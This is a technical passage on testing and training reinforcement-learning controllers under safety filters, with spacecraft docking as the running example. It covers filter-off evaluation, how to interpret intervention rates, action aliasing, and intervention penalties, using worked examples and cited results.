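$$\text{safe actions only:} \quad V(s) = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\}$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The symbol sup is the highest value that any allowed action can reach or approach. The first condition ensures that every action the filter executes is available in the second problem, and the second condition ensures that the policy can obtain any safe action in the first problem by proposing it. The same actions can therefore be executed in both problems, and their equations have the same solution. This means that a policy that is optimal with the filter on earns as much as the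 best policy that is always safe.

The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in the safe set, and that the vehicle's dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time. It concerns the best performance training could eventually reach, so a particular run may fall short.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two approximate filters and five seeds per method. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of policies trained without one. One filter simulated a fallback maneuver before accepting each action and allowed no violations in training. It could rely on a stopped car staying where it is, which a spacecraft in orbit generally does not do.

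The theorem guarantees nothing about how the policy behaves without the filter. In the earlier example, a deputy is closing at 0.40 m/s from 100 m away. One policy always proposes the largest thrust toward the chief that the filter will accept. Another always proposes a full 1 N, which the filter cuts to the same value. With the filter on, both policies produce the same flight and earn the same return. With it off, the first still obeys the speed limit, but after about 39 seconds the second is 20 m from the chief and moving at 3.7 m/s, about 18 times the docking limit.

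### Policies that cooperate with their filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) strengthens the case for training and flying with the same filter. Wu, Yang and colleagues extended the theory to two-player games and trained four-legged robots to race past each other to a touchdown line. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers argue that policies trained with a filter learn to choose tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections from it.

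To test this, they added the same filter to policies trained without it by four other methods. In the version of the game where both robots attacked, the share of games without a safety violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7 points. The policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games, and none of the others won more than 56%. In a second version, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter reduced the win rates of three of the four methods. The largest fall was from 68% to 46%.

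*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with a simulated car. Policies trained with the filter earned an average return of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for policies trained without it and given the filter afterward.

A policy that cooperates with the filter in this sense may still depend on it. Wu and colleagues tested the other methods with and without the filter, but their own policies only with it, so their results don't show how those policies would play alone. This matters because the filter didn't prevent every violation. Even the policies that had trained with it violated a safety rule in about 10% of games.

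### Filter faults, later changes and sensor errors

The objection is convincing where performance is concerned. An evaluator who wants to predict how the complete system will behave in normal operation should test it with the filter on. The filter-off test becomes relevant when the theorem's assumptions fail, which can happen on a spacecraft in at least three ways.

A fault may disable the filter and let the policy's raw commands through to the thrusters. Suppose this happens in one of every 1,000 missions. At the filter-off success rates in the table, the fault would cause policies trained with a filter and no penalty to fail to dock in 66 of every 100,000 missions, compared with 7 for policies trained with only a violation penalty. Both rates may be acceptable for a cheap satellite, but an evaluator needs a filter-off test to calculate them.

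This estimate assumes that faults are equally likely for both policies. Some faults, such as a solver that finds no safe action, are more likely near the edge of the safe set, where a policy that depends on the filter may spend much of its time. But some filters respond to a fault by handing control to a backup controller. The policy's unfiltered behavior doesn't matter for those faults, so the evaluator should check which faults let the policy's raw commands through.

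A filter can also fail because of a poor setting. In one task used by Zhang and colleagues, the reward was highest outside the safe region, so the policy had an incentive to leave it. Their filter was a neural network that learned to avoid unsafe actions through a penalty. The share of safe episodes fell from 99.99% with half the standard maximum penalty to 0.01% with a quarter of it. The researchers use the theorem by Oh and colleagues to justify their method, but note that it guarantees nothing for a learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one.

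Engineers may also change the filter after training. Speed limits vary between studies, and a mission team could tighten its own after a close call. The theorem would then no longer cover the policy, which had trained with a different filter. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes how this can cause failures in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Corrections missing from the training data push the robot into unfamiliar states, where its policy chooses unreliable actions and the task fails. The touchdown results are an extreme example of the same problem, since those policies had trained with no filter. After any significant change to the filter, the team should repeat the tests with and without the new filter.

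Finally, the policy and the filter may share a faulty sensor. The theorem assumes that both receive the true state, and the docking study also gave its policies exact measurements. Suppose a navigation error makes the closing speed look 0.05 m/s lower than it is. If a deputy 100 m from the chief is closing at 0.45 m/s, the filter receives a reading of 0.40 m/s, detects no violation of the 0.41 m/s limit, and does not intervene. A policy that normally approaches at 0.30 m/s would still be safe with this error, but one that relies on the filter to hold it just below the limit would not. The filter-off test can reveal this difference if the evaluator records how much margin the policy keeps on its own.

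The evaluator can also add sensor errors to both the filtered and the unfiltered runs. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports that a filter with an exact simulator raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points for several robot policies. The researchers also measured the benefit when the object positions the filter read contained random errors, which is closer to conditions in orbit.

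### How to run the test

The evaluator first stops the policy from learning and turns off any random exploration. The actuator limits must stay in place, because only the safety filter should differ between the two conditions.

Both conditions should use the same initial states. In the three-dimensional docking group that succeeded in 89% of episodes with the filter and 92% without it, the filter made only one change in 1,000 episodes. With identical starts and no randomness in the policy, the two conditions could have differed in at most one episode, so the gap of three percentage points must have come from different starting positions or random actions. Using the same starts also lets the evaluator count the episodes that succeed only with the filter and replay them to find out what went wrong without it.

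Some unfiltered runs need to start in the middle of an approach, not only far from the chief, because a real filter could fail when a policy that depends on it is already moving at the speed limit. The evaluator can start these runs from states saved during the filtered runs.

A check that is independent of the filter should count violations both with the filter on and with it off. The same three-dimensional group averaged 1.16 violations per episode with the filter off, even though the filter had made almost no corrections when it was on. An episode without interventions is the same as an unfiltered one, so similar violations must have gone uncorrected in the filtered runs. The filter and the violation counter probably used slightly different criteria. The evaluator should report violations alongside success, return and episode length, since each of those three measures missed a problem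 in at least one of the examples above.

The policy that will fly on the spacecraft needs its own filter-off test, even if other policies from the same training method performed well. Testing several seeds shows how reliably the method produces policies that work without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues recommend at least five seeds and used ten. Results for each seed should appear separately, next to those of policies trained without a filter.

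Spacecraft controllers should be tested without the filter only in simulation, because the test is meant to find out whether the policy crashes. The simulator can let an episode continue after a recoverable violation such as speeding, but should end it at a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues flew small quadrotors without a filter after their policies had done well in simulation. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. That failure rate is tolerable for small drones in a laboratory, but not for a satellite.

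## What the filter itself contributes to the count

An intervention rate depends on the filter's settings as well as the policy's proposed actions, so unlike a filter-off test, it cannot show what the policy does alone. The same policy can have a rate near zero with one filter and 100% with another, even if both enforce the same rule.

### A spacecraft coasting toward its target

Suppose a 12 kg deputy coasts straight toward the chief at 0.35 m/s, and its policy never proposes any thrust. To keep the example simple, ignore the orbital terms, so that the speed stays constant unless the filter acts. The rule is the speed limit from the docking studies, 0.2 m/s plus 2*n* times the distance *d*, where 2*n* is 0.002054 per second. The deputy breaks the limit when

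$$0.2 + 0.002054\,d = 0.35, \qquad \text{so} \quad d = 73.0\ \text{m}$$

An optimizing filter acts earlier than this. The margin is *h* = 0.2 + 2*nd* − *v*, where *v* is the closing speed. While the deputy coasts, the distance falls by *v* meters each second, so the margin shrinks at a rate of 2*nv*. If the designer sets α(*h*) to *k* times *h*, the barrier condition becomes

$$\dot h + kh \ge 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; -2nv + kh \ge 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; h \ge \frac{2nv}{k}$$

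The filter first acts when the margin falls to 2*nv*/*k*. Substituting this into the definition of *h* gives the distance:

$$d_{\text{first}} = \frac{v - 0.2}{2n} + \frac{v}{k} = 73.0 + \frac{0.35}{k}$$

The filter first acts at 76.5 m with *k* = 0.1 per second and at 108 m with *k* = 0.01 per second. The deputy covers *v*/*k* meters in 1/*k* seconds, so the filter starts 10 seconds before the violation in the first case and 100 seconds before it in the second.

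The first corrections are tiny. One second after the filter starts to act, it brakes with about 0.0009 N if *k* is 0.1 and 0.00009 N if *k* is 0.01. The policy never slows down by itself, so the filter keeps braking gently for the rest of the approach.

A switching filter that looks one second ahead, with a backup controller that brakes at 1 N, would intervene only twice on the same approach. It would step in just before 73 m, slow the deputy to 0.27 m/s in one second and return control to the policy. The deputy would reach the speed limit again at about 32 m, where a second burst of braking would slow it to 0.18 m/s, which is within the limit at any distance. The table compares the three filters between 108 m and 20 m from the chief, with one timestep per second.

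| | Switching | Optimizing, *k* = 0.1 | Optimizing, *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First acts at | 73 m | 76.5 m | 108 m |
| Timesteps with an intervention | 2 of 320 | 192 of 282 | 291 of 291 |
| Intervention rate | 0.6% | 68% | 100% |
| Largest correction | 1 N | 0.008 N | 0.006 N |
| Total reduction in speed | 0.17 m/s | 0.11 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Interventions above 0.01 N | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two optimizing filters slow the deputy by almost the same amount, although one intervenes about 100 more times. A tolerance of 1% of the thruster limit, or 0.01 N, reverses the ranking, leaving the switching filter with two interventions and the optimizing filters with none. The filter also affects whether the approach succeeds. Under the switching filter the deputy docks, but under either optimizing filter it reaches 20 m at about 0.24 m/s, which is within the speed limit but too fast to count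 as docking.

### The same pattern in the docking study

The 2022 docking study by Hamilton and colleagues shows a similar contrast between filters. Policies trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations are the most useful for this comparison, because they rarely broke a rule on their own. The table compares their results with those of policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, using PPO in two-dimensional docking. Percentages are intervention rates.

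| Filter in the test | Interventions per episode, penalty | Violations per episode with the filter off, penalty | Interventions per episode, no penalty | Violations per episode with the filter off, no penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit switching | 1.0 (0.1%) | 1.1 | 269 (60%) | 132 |
| Implicit switching | 0.6 (0.1%) | 1.0 | 191 (30%) | 144 |
| Explicit optimizing | 135 (17%) | 1.2 | 320 (65%) | 126 |
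| Implicit optimizing | 138 (18%) | 1.0 | 337 (56%) | 144 |

Without a filter, all four groups of penalty-trained policies broke a rule on about one timestep per episode. Yet the optimizing filters intervened more than 100 times as often as the switching filters.

This comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained new policies for each filter, even in groups that never used a filter in training. The four penalty-trained groups docked in 68% to 93% of unfiltered episodes, so their policies were not equally good. But their violation counts were nearly the same, and differences between the policies are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap in interventions.

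Hamilton and colleagues write that a switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, while an optimizing filter makes minimal corrections that guide the spacecraft away from the boundary. Early braking, as in the coasting example, is probably only part of the explanation, because the average correction with the optimizing filters in the penalty-trained groups was about 0.24 N, 30 times the largest correction in the example.

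The rest may come from short pushes toward the chief. The barrier condition limits how fast the margin can shrink, even when plenty of margin is left. Suppose the margin is 0.05 m/s and the policy proposes 0.3 N toward the chief for one second. The push would add 0.025 m/s to the closing speed and use about half the margin, so a switching filter would allow it. An optimizing filter with *k* = 0.1 lets the margin shrink by only 0.005 m/s in that second, so it cuts the push to about 0.05 N, a correction of 0.25 N to an action that would not have broken the limit.

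The choice of filter mattered much less for the policies trained without a penalty. Their counts ranged from 191 to 337, a factor of less than two. The switching filters therefore separated good policies from poor ones far more clearly than the optimizing filters did. The intervention rate rose from 0.1% for the penalty-trained policies to 60% for the others with the explicit switching filter, compared with a rise from 17% to 65% with the explicit optimizing filter.

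Comparing intervention counts across different filters can reverse a safety ranking of policies. Of the four groups of penalty-trained SAC policies in two-dimensional docking, the one tested with the implicit optimizing filter had the fewest violations when flying without a filter, at 9.6 per episode, but the most interventions, at 242. The group tested with the explicit switching filter had the most violations, at 17.9 per episode, but only 11 interventions.

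In three-dimensional docking, neither switching filter intervened on the penalty-trained PPO policies in 1,000 episodes. The explicit optimizing filter intervened 62 times per episode. With the implicit optimizing filter, which intervened at every step, the policies rarely docked.

Other results with that last filter suggest that the policy no longer influenced the flight. Three groups of PPO policies had trained with the filter, one without a penalty, one with an intervention penalty, and one on corrected data. With the filter on, all three had an average return of −10.4772, an average episode length of 727.078 steps and a success rate of 2.9%. Their average corrections ranged from 0.8 to 5.4, so they were proposing different actions. The filter evidently executed the same actions whatever the policy proposed, so an intervention rate of 100% gave no information about which policies were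 better.

### What triggers an intervention

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that intervenes only on unsafe actions. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, most practical filters instead calculate a safety margin and execute the policy's action only if the margin is above a set minimum. Raising that minimum generally makes the filter intervene more often on the same policy.

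Some triggers compare the policy with another controller. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) studies training in which a "teacher" policy can take over from a "student" that is still learning. An action-based trigger gives the teacher control when the student's behavior differs too much from the teacher's. This works well if the teacher is excellent, but it can penalize a student that has found a better behavior. In the paper's example, a car is behind a slow vehicle. The student tries to overtake, but the cautious teacher would stay behind, so the teacher takes over every time and the car never overtakes.

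Their alternative is a value-based trigger, which compares expected results instead of actions. For a single proposed action *a*, it intervenes when

$$V^{\text{teacher}}(s) - Q^{\text{teacher}}(s,a) > \varepsilon$$

Here *V* is the teacher's estimate of the return if it takes control in state *s*, and *Q* is its estimate if it takes control after the student's action. The threshold ε is the largest loss allowed. If overtaking leads to a good result, *V* − *Q* is small or negative and the student may overtake.

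What an intervention means depends on what triggers it. With an action-based trigger, it means that the policy's action differed from the other controller's, but the other controller may have been the worse of the two. With a value-based trigger, it means that the action had a low estimated value, but the reason could be lost time or wasted fuel as well as danger. Xue and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts a penalty for safety violations from the reward, and the weight on this penalty affects which actions trigger an intervention.

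A filter can also learn when to intervene. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter is itself a neural network trained with PPO. Its reward includes penalties for safety violations and large corrections, and a bonus when the correction is below a small threshold. The engineers who set the weights of these terms partly determine how often the trained filter intervenes.

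Some filters are designed to correct actions that already satisfy the safety condition. The filter in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* estimates how much correction a flight will need later, and may make a small correction now to avoid larger ones. Its tests on a simulated quadrotor used the same conventional autopilot, obstacles and barrier condition as the tests of the standard filter, so the 50% reduction in intervention effort came entirely from the change of filter.

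Finally, an intervention may have nothing to do with the policy's latest action. The 2021 docking comparison by Dunlap and colleagues describes a latched backup mode that takes over after a fault, or when a human operator wants to pause and investigate. An evaluator should leave periods in this mode out of the policy's intervention rate and report them separately.

### Necessary and unnecessary interventions

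*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison than the docking study because it reports tests of the same policies with two filters. The policies controlled eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, self-driving cars and a pole balanced on a moving cart. One filter, from earlier research, predicts the next state and checks it with a polynomial formula. The other, called Aegis, calculates what a simple backup controller would do and switches to that controller if the policy's command differs by more than a threshold.

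Without a filter, the policies violated a safety rule in an average of 79 out of 1,000 runs. Both filters prevented every violation, but the older one intervened 473 times on average and Aegis 313 times. In one of the self-driving tasks, the counts were 292 and 139. Both counts came from the same policy, but an evaluator who saw only the numbers might conclude that they came from two policies, one twice as good as the other.

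The intervention counts were also a poor guide to which policies were most dangerous. The quadcopter policy violated a rule in 182 of 1,000 unfiltered runs, and one of the cart policies did so in only 47. Aegis, however, intervened 232 times for the quadcopter and 1,133 times for the cart.

Shi and colleagues call an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation, and unnecessary if no violation would have happened without it. The share of interventions that were necessary was 10.2% higher on average with Aegis than with the older filter. The number of necessary interventions can differ from the number of violations in unfiltered runs because each intervention puts the vehicle on a new path. That path may avoid some later violations and lead toward others that the policy would not have reached alone.

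An optimization procedure that favored few violations and a high proportion of necessary interventions set the threshold for Aegis. With random thresholds instead, the average number of interventions rose from 313 to 642, and 117 of 1,000 runs were unsafe, which is worse than having no filter. A high intervention count can therefore result from a badly tuned filter, and it doesn't show that the filter is keeping the vehicle safe.

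### Breaking the count down by constraint

The rules that a filter enforces also affect how often it intervenes. The 2024 inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues covers many rules at once. Its deputy spacecraft has six degrees of freedom, controlling its position along three axes and its orientation around three.

The researchers trained ten policies with the filter and ten without it, and tested each policy on the same 100 cases. Both groups typically completed the inspection. The table shows the average percentage of timesteps on which the policies broke each rule.

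| Constraint | Trained and tested without the filter | Trained and tested with the filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any constraint | 4.736% | 0.215% |
| Speed limit that tightens near the chief | 4.242% | 0.001% |
| Path that avoids a collision for 500 s if the thrusters fail | 0.989% | 0% |
| Sensor at least 40° away from the Sun | 0.496% | 0% |
| Minimum distance from the chief | 0.144% | 0% |
| Maximum distance from the chief | 0.003% | 0% |
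| Maximum speed of 5 m/s along each axis | 0% | 0.061% to 0.079% per axis |
| Maximum temperature | 0% | 0.007% |

These percentages count violations rather than interventions, but a filter that enforces the speed limit must intervene wherever a policy would otherwise break it. The percentages for the individual rules add up to more than 4.736% because a policy can break several rules at once. If the designers had left out the speed limit, the overall figure without the filter would have been between 1.0%, if violations of the other rules overlapped as much as possible, and 1.6%, if they never overlapped.

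Dunlap and colleagues describe the speed limit as very restrictive and note that it does not help the policy complete the inspection. At 100 m, however, it was more than twice the limit in the 2022 docking study. Under the docking study's limit, the same flights would have had at least as many violations.

The last two rows show violations that occurred only with the filter. The researchers attribute these to conflicts between constraints, which the filter resolved with its slack variables. The policies with the filter also used more fuel, enough to change the deputy's speed by a total of 15.9 m/s, compared with 10.9 m/s for the others, and took about 230 seconds longer. Since the two groups had trained differently, these results do not show how much of the extra fuel use was due directly to the filter's corrections.

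### Separating the policy's share from the filter's

An evaluator can separate the filter's contribution from the policy's with three sets of simulations. The first set keeps the policy and starting positions fixed and changes *k*, the type of filter, or the list of constraints, one at a time. If the intervention rate rises from 1% to 60% when only *k* changes, that setting caused most of the interventions at the higher rate.

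Each filter needs its own full simulation. Feeding the logged proposals from one run into a second filter is quicker, but the results are reliable only up to the first timestep where the two filters execute different actions. After that, the spacecraft would have been in a different state, and the policy might have proposed different actions.

The second set of simulations keeps the filter fixed and replaces the policy with reference controllers whose behavior is well understood. A controller that coasts toward the chief at 0.19 m/s stays within the speed limit at every distance. An optimizing filter with *k* = 0.1 or 0.01 would never correct it before docking. With *k* = 0.005, the filter would start braking at about 33 m and intervene in about a sixth of the timesteps between 100 m and 20 m. A similar rate for a learned policy with that filter would therefore not, by itself, be a reason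 for concern.

Before testing their learned policies, Dunlap and colleagues checked that their filter worked by running it for 2,000 seconds with a conventional controller designed to push against the safety limits. The intervention rate of such an aggressive controller would also provide a high-end comparison, showing how high the count gets when a controller keeps pushing against those limits.

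In the third set, the evaluator restores the state just before an intervention, turns the filter off and lets the policy continue. The intervention was necessary, in the sense that Shi and colleagues use, if a violation follows, and unnecessary if the policy corrects itself in time. Suppose a second policy coasts at 0.35 m/s like the one in the first example, but would brake on its own at 90 m. With *k* = 0.01, the log would show the same small corrections for both policies at first, and only the replay would show that the second was about to slow down anyway.

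With an optimizing filter, it makes little sense to skip a single correction and turn the filter back on for the next timestep. In the coasting example, each correction changes the deputy's speed by less than 0.001 m/s, and later corrections would make up for a skipped one. Each correction would look unnecessary by itself, although the deputy would break the limit without any of them. The replay should therefore start at the beginning of an unbroken run of interventions and leave the filter off.

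The length of the replay also affects which interventions count as necessary. At 108 m, the coasting deputy is still 100 seconds away from breaking the limit, so the filter's first correction would count as unnecessary in a 60-second replay but necessary in a 120-second one. Recording the time until the violation avoids this problem. For the first intervention in the coasting example, that time is 100 seconds with *k* = 0.01, 10 seconds with *k* = 0.1, and no more than one second with the switching filter. A policy that is often within a second or two of a violation deserves much closer attention than one whose filter intervenes a minute and a half early.

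## How training under a filter changes what interventions mean

How a policy was trained affects how an evaluator should interpret the filter's interventions. If a policy trains without a filter and flies too fast, it may crash and lose reward. Training therefore tends to remove the behavior, and any unsafe proposal that remains is a mistake that training failed to correct. If the policy trains with a filter, the filter slows the spacecraft and prevents the crash, so the policy may keep proposing unsafe speeds because training never gave it a reason to stop. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the filter was on during training, which action (the proposed or the filtered one) went into the training data, and whether interventions reduced the policy's reward.

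### Why mild and extreme proposals earn the same reward

An optimizing filter can turn many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose a deputy is approaching the chief just under the speed limit, and the filter allows at most 0.02 N of further thrust toward the chief but does not restrict sideways thrust. In the table, the first number in each pair is thrust toward the chief and the second is sideways thrust.

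| Proposed action (N) | Executed action (N) | Correction size (N) |
|---|---|---:|
| (0.02, 0.30) | (0.02, 0.30) | 0 |
| (0.10, 0.30) | (0.02, 0.30) | 0.08 |
| (0.50, 0.30) | (0.02, 0.30) | 0.48 |
| (1.00, 0.30) | (0.02, 0.30) | 0.98 |

The spacecraft receives the same push in all four cases, so it reaches the same next state and earns the same reward. Many training algorithms use a second network, called a critic, to estimate the return that follows each action. They then shift the policy toward actions with higher estimates. An accurate critic gives all four proposals the same value, because

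$$Q(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

and neither the reward *r* nor the next state *s*′ differs between them. The critic's estimate is flat in the direction of thrust toward the chief, so a policy that proposes 1 N has no reason to move to 0.10 N or 0.02 N. Training can still improve the sideways thrust, because changing 0.30 N to 0.40 N changes the flight.

The general rule uses the normal cone, which is the set of directions that point straight out of the safe set at a given boundary action *u*<sub>b</sub>:

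$$N(u_b) = \{\,n : n \cdot (u - u_b) \le 0 \ \text{ for every safe action } u\,\}$$

If the set of safe actions is convex, the filter replaces every unsafe proposal that lies in one of these directions from *u*<sub>b</sub> with *u*<sub>b</sub> itself. There is only one such direction on a straight edge, as in the table, but at a corner the directions form a wedge. If a second constraint capped sideways thrust at 0.30 N, the proposals (0.10, 0.90), (0.50, 0.40) and (1.00, 1.00) would all become (0.02, 0.30), and training would get no guidance on either component.

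A switching filter loses even more information, since it replaces every rejected proposal in a given state with the same backup action.

Correction size still shows how far the proposed action was from the safe one, which matters if the filter fails. But after training of this kind, a correction of 0.98 N doesn't mean the policy learned to prefer a hard push over a gentle one. The extra thrust could be left over from the network's initial weights or from random exploration.

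### The filter as part of the environment or part of the policy

Developers can connect the filter to training in two ways. They can treat it as part of the environment, in which case the training algorithm sees the proposed action and whatever happens next. The algorithm itself needs no changes. Alternatively, they can make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. In the example above, that calculation gives

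$$\frac{\partial u_{\text{executed}}}{\partial u_{\text{proposed}}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros in the top row mean that changing the proposed thrust toward the chief has no effect on the executed action. At the corner, all four entries would be zero, so the task reward would give the policy no signal in that state.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. They also proved that the two arrangements produce identical updates for some algorithms, including Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), whose policies sample actions from a learned distribution. The updates differ for Twin-Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3), whose policies output a single action. Where an accurate critic would be flat, errors in the critic can still provide a slope if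 the filter is part of the environment, but the gradient is exactly zero if the filter is part of the policy.

The researchers compared the arrangements on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each setup. Without a remedy for aliasing, TD3 had a better average return with the filter in the environment on three tasks: balancing a quadrotor (−49 against −66), managing a building's battery and heat pump (−16 against −26), and steering around obstacles (−34 against −51). On the fourth, a pendulum, it did slightly better with the filter in the policy (−10.5 against −11.5).

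If the filter is the policy's last layer, the software may record the filtered output as the policy's action, in which case the log will show no interventions. The evaluator should check that the log includes the network's output before filtering.

### Training on corrected actions

Hamilton and colleagues trained PPO policies on corrected data, which lists the executed action in place of the proposed one, and these policies almost never docked. Valid commands lie between −1 and 1 on each axis, but the policies' average correction was between 9.6 and 19.5 in six of the eight docking experiments and about 5 in the other two.

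The study gives no formula for the correction, but values this large probably include the PPO networks' unbounded outputs. The filter-off results suggest that the simulator did not clip these outputs either. In three-dimensional docking with an explicit switching filter, episodes run with the filter off averaged 14.753 steps and 14.753 violations, so every step, including the first, was a violation. A deputy that starts at rest and applies 1 N on each axis reaches only 0.14 m/s after one second, and the speed limit at 100 m is 0.41 m/s, so the simulated spacecraft must have received much more thrust than the stated limits allow.

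Unlimited network outputs made these proposals possible but do not explain them, because the other PPO groups used the same networks and had average corrections below 2.6. A plausible explanation, which the study did not test, is that the corrected data recorded the filter's actions instead of the policy's proposals. PPO treats recorded actions as samples from the current policy. It moves the center of the policy's action distribution toward actions that did better than expected and away from those that did worse. Recorded actions normally fall on both sides of the center, but corrected actions fall mainly on the safe side, so a worse-than-expected result pushes the proposals further from safe actions. The filter still executes a safe action, and the reward does not reflect the drift.

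The SAC policies had bounded outputs. Those trained on corrected data had average corrections of 0.4 to 2.0, mostly close to the values for other SAC policies.

### Constant and proportional penalties

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. A constant penalty subtracts the same amount each time. A proportional penalty, in the form that Markgraf and colleagues used, grows with the square of the correction size:

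$$\text{penalty} = w\,\|u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}}\|^2$$

With *w* = 1, the penalties for the three unsafe proposals in the table above would be 0.006, 0.23 and 0.96. Any reduction in excess thrust now lowers the penalty, although the incentive weakens as the proposal approaches the boundary.

A constant penalty is the same for all three proposals, so it doesn't teach the policy which unsafe actions are closer to being safe. The policy can learn from the penalty only if some of its random actions are safe. Suppose the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 N. A policy centered on 0.10 N will propose a safe action about 21% of the time, so it can learn that safe actions avoid the penalty. A policy centered on 1 N will almost never propose one.

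The docking study's constant penalty was only 0.001, the same size as the deputy's reward for moving 8 cm closer to the chief, but it had a large effect in some PPO groups. The table gives per-episode averages for policies trained with each filter, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Task and filter | Interventions, filter on | Violations, filter off |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2D, explicit switching | 242 → 1.1 | 155 → 1.2 |
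| 2D, implicit switching | 137 → 108 | 148 → 148 |
| 2D, explicit optimizing | 288 → 199 | 127 → 153 |
| 2D, implicit optimizing | 290 → 205 | 115 → 156 |
| 3D, explicit switching | 149 → 0 | 134 → 1.0 |
| 3D, implicit switching | 153 → 0.001 | 152 → 1.2 |
| 3D, explicit optimizing | 296 → 65 | 133 → 6.0 |

In four of the seven groups, the penalty nearly eliminated violations with the filter off, which is good evidence that it can reduce dependence on the filter. With the optimizing filters in two dimensions, interventions fell by about 30%, but the number of violations with the filter off rose, partly because those episodes became longer. As a share of timesteps, these violations fell from over 90% to about 40%, so the policies had improved but still needed the filter.

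Proportional penalties did best in the training experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, but they don't always help. Markgraf and colleagues tried four values of *w*. The table shows some of their results for the largest, *w* = 2, with the filter on and treated as part of the environment.

| Task and algorithm | Interventions per episode | Return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194 → 46 | −49.4 → −42.8 |
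| Building energy, A2C | 17.5 → 2.2 | −14.1 → −13.4 |
| Building energy, TD3 | 17.2 → 0 | −16.1 → −20.9 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0.01 → 0 | −11.5 → −45.5 |
| Obstacle course, A2C | 57 → 100 | −19.5 → −56.1 |

The first two rows show fewer interventions and a better return, as a developer would hope. In the next two, interventions disappeared and performance got worse. The pendulum policy had almost no interventions to begin with, so the penalty had few to remove. On the obstacle course, where an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, the penalty increased interventions and greatly lowered the return. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the conflict between the task and safety, since the best route passes close to the obstacles.

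### Treating an intervention as the end of the episode

An older approach makes an intervention look like a failure to the training algorithm. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compared the estimated risk of the policy's action with the risk of letting a backup controller choose. Their filter intervenes when the difference is above a threshold η:

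$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

Here *Q̄* is the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state, with later failures counting for less, and μ is the backup controller. The rule resembles the value-based trigger of Xue and colleagues, but it compares only risk.

The backup controller then steers the vehicle to safety, but the training data instead records the policy entering a state that it can never leave and receiving a reward of −1, when ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1. The policy gets no reward for anything the backup achieves, so training gives it no incentive to rely on the backup.

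This approach guarantees that if training gets within ε of the best possible return on the modified problem, the policy's risk when flying without the filter is at most the backup controller's risk plus ε. Risk is at most 1, but returns can be much larger, so the guarantee is weak unless training comes very close to the best return. With a discount factor of 0.99, returns can reach 100, and training would have to come within 0.01 of the best return to guarantee no more than one percentage point of added risk.

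The policy's return can also fall short of any comparison policy's by up to 2*P*/(1 − γ) + ε, where *P* is the probability that the filter would interrupt the comparison policy. At the same discount factor, if *P* is 1%, the shortfall can be as large as 2 out of a possible 100, plus ε. A filter that often blocks good maneuvers can therefore produce a policy that avoids interventions by giving up those maneuvers.

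In simulated robotics tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that policies trained this way with PPO performed well and could run safely without the filter.

### Training a spacecraft controller to need fewer corrections

The imitation-learning controller in *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* was trained without a filter in the loop and learned to need less correction. Its task was to fly around a target without entering a 10 m keep-out sphere, then approach through a cone only 3° from axis to edge. Training compared the network's command in each state with the expert's, so a command further from the expert's had a larger error, and action aliasing didn't arise.

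After the initial training, the developers added a penalty for commands that would break the filter's barrier condition:

$$L_{\text{safety}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,-H(x,\pi(x)))^2\big]$$

*H* is negative when the command breaks the condition. The penalty is zero for any command that satisfies the condition, even narrowly. A similar term rewarded commands that helped the spacecraft settle at its hold points. In 50 simulated runs, the resulting controller needed smaller filter corrections than one trained only to imitate the expert.

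The smaller corrections are encouraging, but the penalty used the same barrier condition as the filter. They show that the network learned this condition, but it may not keep a wide margin or satisfy a different condition. The filter also corrected commands to help the spacecraft settle, so some of the reduction in corrections may have come from better stability instead of better safety.

### A policy that plans around its filter

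A policy can also have a low intervention rate because it has learned how much risk it can take without triggering the filter. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits earned more reward because they reduced communication. If a prediction showed the vehicle tilting too far or leaving its allowed area, a filter switched to a conventional controller and the shortest wait. The policy lost 100 points for each override, more than five times the most it could otherwise earn in a step.

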